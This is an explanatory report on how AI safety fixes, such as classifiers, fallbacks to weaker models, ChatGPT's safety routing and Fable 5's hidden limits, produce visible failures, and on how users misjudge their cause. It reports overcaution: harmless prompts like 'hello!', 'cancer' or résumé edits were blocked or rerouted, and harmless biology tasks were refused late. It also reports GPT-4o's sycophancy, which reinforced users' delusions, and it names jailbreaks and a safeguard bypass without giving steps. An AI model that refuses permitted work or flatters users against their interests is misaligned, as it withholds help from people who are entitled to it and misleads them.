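# AI safety fixes that cause new failures, and how users misjudge the cause

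## Where safety fixes act and what users can see

Companies that run chatbots keep making safety fixes, which are changes meant to prevent harm. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, add filters, send some conversations to a different model, or adjust its tone. Some fixes also cause new problems. The chatbot may refuse a harmless question, give weaker answers than before, or become stiff when people had liked how it talked. A problem like this is a visible failure if the user can notice it.

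Users see the failure but not the fix. They often form a folk explanation, an account of how the system works based on their own experience and what other users tell them. Common explanations are that the company is cutting costs, has switched to a worse model, or is politically biased, and sometimes these are right. Misattribution means blaming a visible failure on something other than what the evidence shows caused it.

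Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected about 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that negative posts were nearly twice as common as positive ones. Companies read such complaints. Users' ratings can also feed the reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely than others, so a mistaken complaint can influence how the model is trained.

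### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, why snake venom lowers blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The student's question is harmless, but it concerns how a poison acts on the body, which is the sort of content safety systems are designed to detect. Products differ in the number and order of their safety steps, but Anthropic has described enough of its own to trace the question through them.

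Before any conversation on Anthropic's website, Claude sees a system prompt, which Anthropic describes as overarching instructions. The April 16, 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, printed in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, includes an instruction to give shorter replies if a conversation "feels risky or off". Another instruction rules out precise diet or exercise numbers anywhere in a conversation where the user shows signs of disordered eating. If the venom question seems "off", the student may get a thin answer with no refusal or notice. A runner who mentions skipping lunch could likewise get no protein target and no notice that one was left out.

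A safety classifier then checks the student's question. This is a separate, smaller AI system that flags requests or answers it classifies as risky. A harmless request that it flags is a false positive. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin". If the classifier blocks the question, it looks to the student as if the model refused. Anthropic can also respond to a flag by sending the model a reminder or warning instead of blocking the request. The answer may then be more guarded, for reasons the student never sees.

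The flag may also change which model answers. In a fallback, a flagged request goes to a less capable model than the one the user chose. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with filters that did this to most biology questions. In safety routing, the system switches to another model because the topic seems sensitive, as OpenAI has done with emotional conversations in ChatGPT. If the company announces the switch, the student at least knows why the answer looks different. Otherwise, the switch is an undisclosed change, meaning a change in behaviour that users do not hear about when it affects them. The student then compares today's answer with last week's and decides that the chatbot has become less capable.

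The model then responds with the habits its training gave it. Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, but a model can learn this too broadly and refuse requests it could safely have answered. This is called over-refusal, and to a user it can look the same as a filter's false positive. Training also shapes a model's manner. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, trace this to the training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. If a company trains sycophancy away so that the chatbot stops confirming people's delusions, other users may find the chatbot cold.

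A final check can examine the answer itself, in which case the student might see a reply appear and then vanish. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that Reddit users complained of refusals and deletions on politically sensitive topics after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. A deletion suggests that something checked the text after the model wrote it, though a Reddit post isn't enough to confirm this.

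Developers who use a model through its API, which lets their software connect to it, skip some of these layers. Researchers mostly test models this way too. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI played a troubled or conspiratorial user, and compared ChatGPT's app with the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating it. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. Through the API, it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. The sample is small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but a gap this large means that API tests can miss the behaviour users are complaining about.

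### One symptom, many causes

Worse answers can come from a fault at any of these steps, or from several causes that have nothing to do with safety. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a problem before answering. A bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt, meant to reduce wordiness, also made the code worse. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, erratic decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem.

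Retraining can produce the same complaint, and its effects may depend on the reasoning setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small open model on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the material was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A user who turned reasoning down to save time could therefore first notice the change weeks after the retraining that caused it. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, in small models, so how often this happens in commercial products is unknown.

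Sometimes a chatbot seems to have changed when it hasn't, because its answers vary each time. Any AI system used to grade those answers also makes mistakes. In Kaplan's example, a model's rate of bad answers goes from 0.4% to 0.9%. Whether that is evidence of a change depends on how much the rate would differ between two runs of the unchanged model. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the measured difference is zero. Few people who complain about a chatbot have a comparison like this, since they are judging a bad week against their memory of a good one.

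### When a complaint counts as a misattribution

Because many causes can fit the same complaint, showing that users misattributed it requires four things: a dated change to the product, a failure that users could see, the cause they named, and evidence of the real cause. The date is needed to tell whether the failure came before or after the supposed fix. Without the users' own words, a researcher can easily credit them with a theory they never held. Evidence of the real cause is usually the hardest to get because the company holds most of it.

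Dates come mainly from changelogs, a company's dated public records of changes, including release notes, status pages and system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards). Anthropic's *Release notes* list launches and new settings by day, and its status-page entry *Model output quality* (2025) tracks one quality incident until it closed on September 17, 2025. These records are incomplete, so the lack of an entry doesn't prove that nothing changed. For example, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use versions it doesn't publish.

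Users may blame a failure on the wrong part of the system. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted filter refusals as wrong answers. Someone who saw only the lower score could conclude that the model was bad at science, when a filter had kept it from answering.

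Users can also locate a problem correctly but misjudge the motive. Claude's answers deteriorated in August and September 2025, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the decline to bugs in the infrastructure that serves the model. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. If that is true, a user who suspected deliberate rationing at the servers was right about where the problem lay but mistook bugs for a company decision.

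Users can also blame safety measures for an unrelated fault. Through early 2026, Claude kept telling people to go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Some people online thought Anthropic had built this in to protect users' wellbeing, and others thought it was meant to save computing power. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. This is evidence against a deliberate feature, but it doesn't establish the cause, and outside experts in the article offered guesses ranging from training data to the system prompt.

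Users can also see a change where there was none. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put each opinion question twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The March 2023 version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and the June version to 7.0%. A user who asked one of those questions on two different days could easily have blamed an update for the different answers. But 27% of the answers changed between the two versions, far more than chance would produce.

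Users may be right. The people who said Claude Code had become less intelligent were describing real changes before Anthropic could confirm them. Suspicion of a hidden limit has also proved correct. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing AI models without telling users, then apologised and made the restriction visible.

### What a model can do and what it does

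Much of the confusion over whether a model has got "worse" comes from conflating its capability, meaning what it can do, with its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) explain in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* why one can change without the other. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and costs so much that companies don't repeat it. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training that companies run regularly, partly to prevent harmful outputs. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability, so we should expect a given model's capabilities to stay roughly the same while its behaviour changes. Filters can also make behaviour differ when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and supplies Mythos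 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to selected organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to the first version of the paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which appeared in July 2023. For a couple of months before that, many enthusiasts had been convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. A widely viewed post claimed that OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs. OpenAI denied this, and the enthusiasts took the denial as gaslighting. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the revised edition of their study, its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones drops from 84.0% to 51.1%.

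Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 test numbers in the first version were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. In most cases, both versions listed possible divisors but answered without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted this to mean that GPT-4 had been bad at the task all along and the update had only changed its default guess.

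The revised study, with 500 primes and 500 composites, supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the June version, which called 99.7% of the numbers composite. But the March version scored 84%, well above what a fixed guess can score on a balanced test. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, so many were even or divisible by 5, and the March version could identify those. The March version also reasoned step by step when asked, and scored only 59.6% without that instruction. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its answers averaged about 4 characters, down from 638. The test shows that the June version had lost the useful habit of reasoning step by step when asked, but it can't show that the model had lost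 the ability.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site couldn't read. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper included that check. With the extra text stripped out, the June version passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for March. It had become better at programming, but its output was less usable for anyone whose software fed it straight into another program.

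Some of the drift looks like a safety fix. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its refusals shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology. Its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A well-known trick for getting around its safeguards worked on 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Chen and colleagues inferred from the outputs that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer.

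The enthusiasts' theory that cost cutting caused the decline was unsupported, but not refuted. They had two dated versions and failures that users could see, but no evidence of the real cause. Zaharia confirmed that he and his coauthors were not alleging deliberate degradation, and Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

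The programmer Willison (2023) doubted the reported decline and thought it more likely that people were noticing old flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Narayanan and Kapoor offered another possible explanation, which takes the complaints more seriously. People build prompts and routines that suit a model's current behaviour, and these stop working when the behaviour shifts. Knowing that the model still has the capability is little comfort to them. Willison also said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

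## Harmless requests blocked or sent to a weaker model

A safety classifier estimates how risky each request looks, and the AI company sets the threshold at which the system blocks a request or sends it to a weaker model. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but catches more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some harmless requests look just like harmful ones. For example, an engineer checking their own company's software for weaknesses may type the same sentence as someone planning to break into it.

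### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

A hypothetical filter checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It correctly flags 99% of the harmful requests, or 990, and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. About 91% of its 10,980 flags therefore fall on harmless requests. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

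The same million requests would come out differently at other thresholds. The rates in this table are invented too:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 50 | 999 | 51% |
| Middle (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Strict (catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1 | 49,950 | 98% |

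Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches nine more harmful requests but flags 39,960 more harmless ones, or 4,440 for each extra harmful request caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed request could lead to. It would be absurd for a filter against rude jokes, but a company might accept it for a filter against biological weapons.

Anthropic designs its cybersecurity classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a further "safety margin" of requests that are unlikely to do harm. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin.

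A company can also improve the classifier itself so that it flags fewer harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones. This takes longer than moving the threshold, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 before finishing that work.

### Fable 5 from launch to autumn

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. (Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and competitors can use it to copy Claude.) The fallback was public from the start, but "certain" understated its scope, since Anthropic later explained that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but waiting for a more precise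 classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Complaints arrived within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, including one where he typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Someone else asked Anthropic to let the model work on lab management systems that had nothing to do with research. That evening, Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards too strict.

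Published figures for how often Fable 5 fell back range from under 5% to nearly 100%, mostly because they count different things. Anthropic gave the lowest figure in its launch post, where it wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This counts any session with at least one fallback, whether or not the flag was a mistake. Claburn thought it unclear whether the false positive rate was above or below 5%. If Anthropic's figure is right, mistaken fallbacks must have occurred in less than 5% of sessions, because they are a subset of all fallbacks. Mistakes could still have made up a far larger share of flags, as in the invented example. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The Register asked it to quantify the refusals.

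The average also doesn't show who was affected. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist could have met one on almost every question. Testers recorded higher rates than Anthropic's 5% because their tests lean heavily on science and programming, so all of the figures can be true. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the testers' results. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long computer jobs, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Vals AI found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

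On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals at once, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier to block it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

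Anthropic reported that the new classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but warned that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. July 1 is therefore an unusually useful date for studying complaints, because the company had identified both the change and the work it would disrupt. Users had less evidence, because they had spent about three days with the June version before it disappeared. Many were comparing the July version with a first impression.

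Biology users waited until August 7 for a better classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained it on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology requests caught by the launch classifier were harmless.

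The update took effect on Anthropic's own platforms on August 6 and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services later, according to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In the meantime, two people could ask the same biology question on different services and get answers from different models.

Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. A toxicologist doing ordinary work would therefore still be sent to the weaker model, and Anthropic would regard the filter as working as intended. The student who asks about snake venom is a borderline case, because educational questions should now mostly pass but toxicology questions don't.

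Later models kept the safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Kryukov and Petrov tested it with Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and wrote in *Agents on Rails* (2026) that it "does security work now". But Vals AI reported in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that the model still often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many queries in both fields still go to less capable models, and teams with legitimate work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

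The Opus models, which had been the fallback, now have fallbacks too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the more capable Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. The same page says that biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That leaves cybersecurity as the area where harmless requests are most likely to trip the filter, whereas in June the biology filter caught almost everything.

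### How a fallback lowers a test score

Testers mostly reach Fable 5 through the API, which refuses flagged requests by default. A tester can then retry the question on Opus 4.8 or mark it as a failure. Retrying gives a combined score for the two models, which is roughly what a customer with fallback switched on would get. Counting refusals as failures gives a score for Fable 5 alone with its filters on. Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do without its filters.

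Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used the retry method for its main results. On the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, the score was 93.18% with this method and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The difference comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test, or about 75 questions. It probably refused somewhat more, since Opus 4.8 would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but it can't have refused more than 44.4%, the total share marked as failures. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore at least 89%.

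The same choice lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A chemistry teacher would still need to consider the effect of this choice, though someone choosing a model for general office work could ignore it.

In Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming through typed commands, 23 of the 267 tasks needed a fallback to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback and 79.03% when those 23 tasks counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the weaker models solved 16 of the 23, and a customer with fallback on would have lost much less than the lower score suggests.

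Scoring every task rerouted to a weaker model as zero can make the original model look broken. In a hypothetical test of twelve debugging tasks, a model averages 86 out of 100. A new filter then reroutes nine of the tasks, and the tester gives each of them a zero. If the model still averages 86 on the other three, its overall score drops to 21.5. Even perfect scores on those three would raise it only to 25. Someone who saw only the two overall scores would think the model had lost its ability to debug.

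Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains a cleaner comparison, because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without some of the filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in only 20.9% of attempts, but the safeguards removed 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary software bugs, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were half a point apart. How much of the new model's advantage a programmer loses could therefore depend heavily on the kind of task.

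Agents' Last Exam reports a similar pattern. On tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, its pass rate was 22.8%, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Including the diverted tasks roughly doubled Fable 5's deficit, with a combined rate of 22.0% against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. But the diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't isolate the effect of switching models. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because if 35% of tasks had been in the diverted group, the combined rate would be about 21% rather than the reported 22.0%.

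### What changed between June and July

Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, ran two of its tests before the suspension and again after Fable 5 returned. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on APEX-SWE, its software engineering test, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. The test has two parts, integration and observability, which means finding faults from the logs and measurements that running software produces. The integration score fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. The observability score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the overall loss.

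The other test, APEX-Agents, covers law, investment banking and consulting. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the model had solved 246 of 480 tasks. In July it solved 243, and it met an average of 59.2% of the grading criteria in both months.

The loss was mainly in debugging, where Anthropic had said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests. Legal and financial work did not suffer, though we would expect it to if Anthropic had brought back a generally weaker model. Mercor blamed the classifier, which is by far the best explanation of the pattern.

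The scores don't show how many observability tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it did about as well on observability, the system would have had to reroute roughly four-fifths of those tasks to pull the score down to 50.33%. That is a large share for work that is mostly reading logs. Opus 4.8 may be especially weak at this kind of diagnosis, or switching models partway through a task may itself lower the score. Some of the fall could also be due to chance or a change in how Anthropic ran the model. Running the observability tasks on Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filter off, would help separate these possibilities.

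Some of Fable 5's disappointing results had little to do with filters. The software security company Endor Labs gave it 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no safety refusals, "contrary to some community reports", but the model still did not stand out. Endor Labs attributed this partly to timeouts, because Fable 5 spent so long thinking that it ran out of time more often than any other model the company had tested. A user who had read about the filters could easily have blamed them for these results too.

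### What users blamed

Many of the people in Claburn's article identified the cause correctly. Famulare wrote that the "input safety classifier" had triggered the switch, and another bug report cited "safety filters" in its title. Anthropic had announced the fallback, and its apps were supposed to show a notice when it happened. These complaints are therefore accurate reports of false positives, not misattributions. But a reporter selected them, so we can't infer from them how most users understood the problem.

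The tests give little reason to think that Fable 5 itself had deteriorated. On tests that rarely triggered the filters, it performed almost exactly like Mythos 5, and its results on professional work held steady from June to July. Readers could more easily get the idea that it had become a worse model from score tables than from the complaints Claburn collected. But users whose requests fell back did get answers from a worse model. According to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back, and the same message may then trigger the filter again. Someone who asked one biology question in the morning could still be using the weaker model to plan a holiday that afternoon.

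Unutmaz's complaint suggests keyword matching, in which a filter looks for forbidden words regardless of context. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter instead starts with a probe that reads the patterns of activity inside Claude as it processes a request. If these look suspicious, a separate language model trained to judge such cases checks the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. The biology classifier also learns from examples, which Anthropic builds from written rules. At launch this made little practical difference to an immunologist, because a filter that stops almost all biology will stop nearly any sentence containing "cancer". The August update is better evidence against a word list, because the new classifier let through many more everyday health questions while still catching most dangerous research, even though the two share much of their vocabulary.

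Keyword matching also can't explain the "hello!" case. Anthropic says the checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so something the user never typed can cause a block. Famulare had ruled out files and the contents of his code project, but he didn't mention memory. Because he is a disease modeller, his saved memory may well have included some biology. This is a guess, but it would fit his report that the switch happened in nearly every session on his account.

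Others suspected the company's motives. The founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that helps people remove safeguards from models, told The Register that Anthropic was betting its brand on customers putting up with refusals. He also objected to companies centralising control over what people can know. Anthropic concedes a commercial element. It chose to release Fable 5 before the filters were better, even though biology users would have harmless requests blocked or sent to a weaker model. The distillation filter also protects the company from competitors, although Anthropic presents it as a way to stop near-frontier models spreading without safeguards. Suspicion was fully justified in one case, the hidden limits on AI development work, for which Anthropic apologised in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. None of this shows that the biology and cybersecurity filters were a pretext.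 Anthropic had tested the unfiltered model and concluded that it could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to make biological weapons.

Cost saving is a weaker explanation, though users had some reason to suspect it. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in June and planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch. It also charges for some blocked requests even when Claude hasn't begun to answer, which it says is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. But the losses were much more closely related to the subject of the work than to its cost. A company rationing an expensive model would gain most from cutting long jobs, whatever their topic, yet results on APEX-Agents barely changed in the July runs, which used about 1.29 million tokens (short pieces of text) each.

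### What over-refusal tests miss

Researchers had been measuring needless refusals for several years before Fable 5. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise look perfect. OR-Bench, released in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts, found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. In 2025, FalseReject tested 29 models and found that over-refusal persisted even in leading ones.

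Anthropic reported in 2026 that Fable 5 had very low rates of over-refusal on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. The same document records fallbacks to a weaker model in a fifth of Terminal-Bench attempts. The low rates describe how Fable 5 itself responds to a request, while the fallbacks come from classifiers that Anthropic placed around it. A company could therefore train a model to stop refusing harmless requests and still have classifiers that often send users' questions to a weaker one.

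Single-question tests also miss blocks that come late in a task. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many biology tasks in September, including harmless ones. On most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. It had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens by then. In 40% of these late refusals, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for measurements of individual cells. LatchBio took this as a sign that Fable 5.1 was looking at the raw data before it was blocked. Something in the file may therefore have triggered the block, even when the user's question was harmless.

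## Model switches and limits that users were not told about

Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity fallbacks were supposed to come with a notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made safety fixes without telling users. Even if a company has described such a fix in a blog post or deep in a technical document, someone reading a strange answer can't tell that the fix affected it.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

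On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. ChatGPT would do this when it detected signs of acute distress, for example, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better.

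On September 27, an X user published technical data from ChatGPT showing that a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had never mentioned, was answering some messages. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Suppose someone who has chosen GPT-4o tells ChatGPT that their dog has died, and then asks for a banana bread recipe. If the system classifies the first message as touching on what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics", a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics answers it instead of GPT-4o. The switch applies message by message, so the recipe should come from GPT-4o again. Nothing on the screen shows either change, though Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

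The Decoder, a technology news site, read Turley's wording as extending the earlier policy from acute distress to anything emotional. The September 2 post gave acute distress only as an example, so the two descriptions don't strictly conflict. But someone who read that post would have expected the system to step in during a crisis, while Turley's version also covers ordinary grief or an affectionate remark.

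The best public evidence of what triggered the switch comes from one user. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. GPT-5 answered a plain request to distil the last reply, but gpt-5-chat-safety answered when the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". Neither message shows any sign of distress, so harmless messages could trigger the switch. The warmer wording may not be the whole explanation, because the two messages came at different points in a conversation. And 48 exchanges with one persona can't show how often this happened to other people.

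Lex also found that questions about the chatbot's own persona could trigger the switch to the safety model. This makes it less useful to ask ChatGPT which model is active, because the router checks that question like any other message. The safety model could answer it even if GPT-4o wrote the previous reply, or the other way round. Turley didn't say whether ChatGPT would name the model that wrote the previous reply or the one answering the question.

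This arrangement changed within a week, so any user who had worked out in September which model was answering them now had outdated information. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant for enhanced distress recognition and user support* (2025), OpenAI announced on October 3 that the sensitive parts of conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and that ChatGPT would still name the model only when asked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

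### What subscribers believed

Paying users accused OpenAI of secretly moving them to inferior models. One user quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Users could not turn off the routing between models.

These subscribers were right that OpenAI was switching models without telling them when. Whether the replacements were inferior depends on what a person wanted. Someone attached to GPT-4o's manner got a worse conversation from a more guarded model, however capable it was. There is much less evidence that the replacements were less capable or cheaper to run. Reasoning models generally cost more because they produce more text before answering, so sending emotional messages to one would probably not save money. There are no published measurements of gpt-5-chat-safety's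 quality or cost, so the suspicion remains untested for that model.

Users had good reason to be suspicious, though. GPT-5 launched in early August 2025 with a router that chose a model for each job. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some of the models were weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and some suggested that OpenAI was deliberately misleading them. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and brought GPT-4o back for some paying customers. By late September, subscribers knew that ChatGPT could give them a cheaper model without asking, and that the router had already malfunctioned once. They had little chance of telling a safety switch from a cost-saving one. Even Turley compared the safety switch to the routing OpenAI already used for questions that needed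 more thought.

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT-5" without consent?*, a subscriber reported that support staff had attributed the change to safety routing. The subscriber still suspected a bug, because the conversation stayed on the restricted model whatever the topic and whichever model they selected. The suspicion was reasonable, since Turley had described switches that lasted one message. A bug would explain the lock, but so would a router that checks the earlier conversation along with each new message, because one sensitive passage could then keep triggering the switch. Support may therefore have been right about safety routing but not explained why the switch persisted.

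### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it decided to weaken some of Fable 5's answers while they still appeared to come from the same model. The passage describing this was in the 319-page system card published with the model on June 9, and it attracted wide attention after a reader, Jonathon Ready, pointed it out. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

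The limits applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. It listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, in this case to make the model less useful for a particular kind of work. With any of these methods, an engineer would still get an answer from Fable 5, and it might look like an honest attempt.

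Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. But AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer. If these organisations sent 1% of all requests, the share would fall to about 3%.

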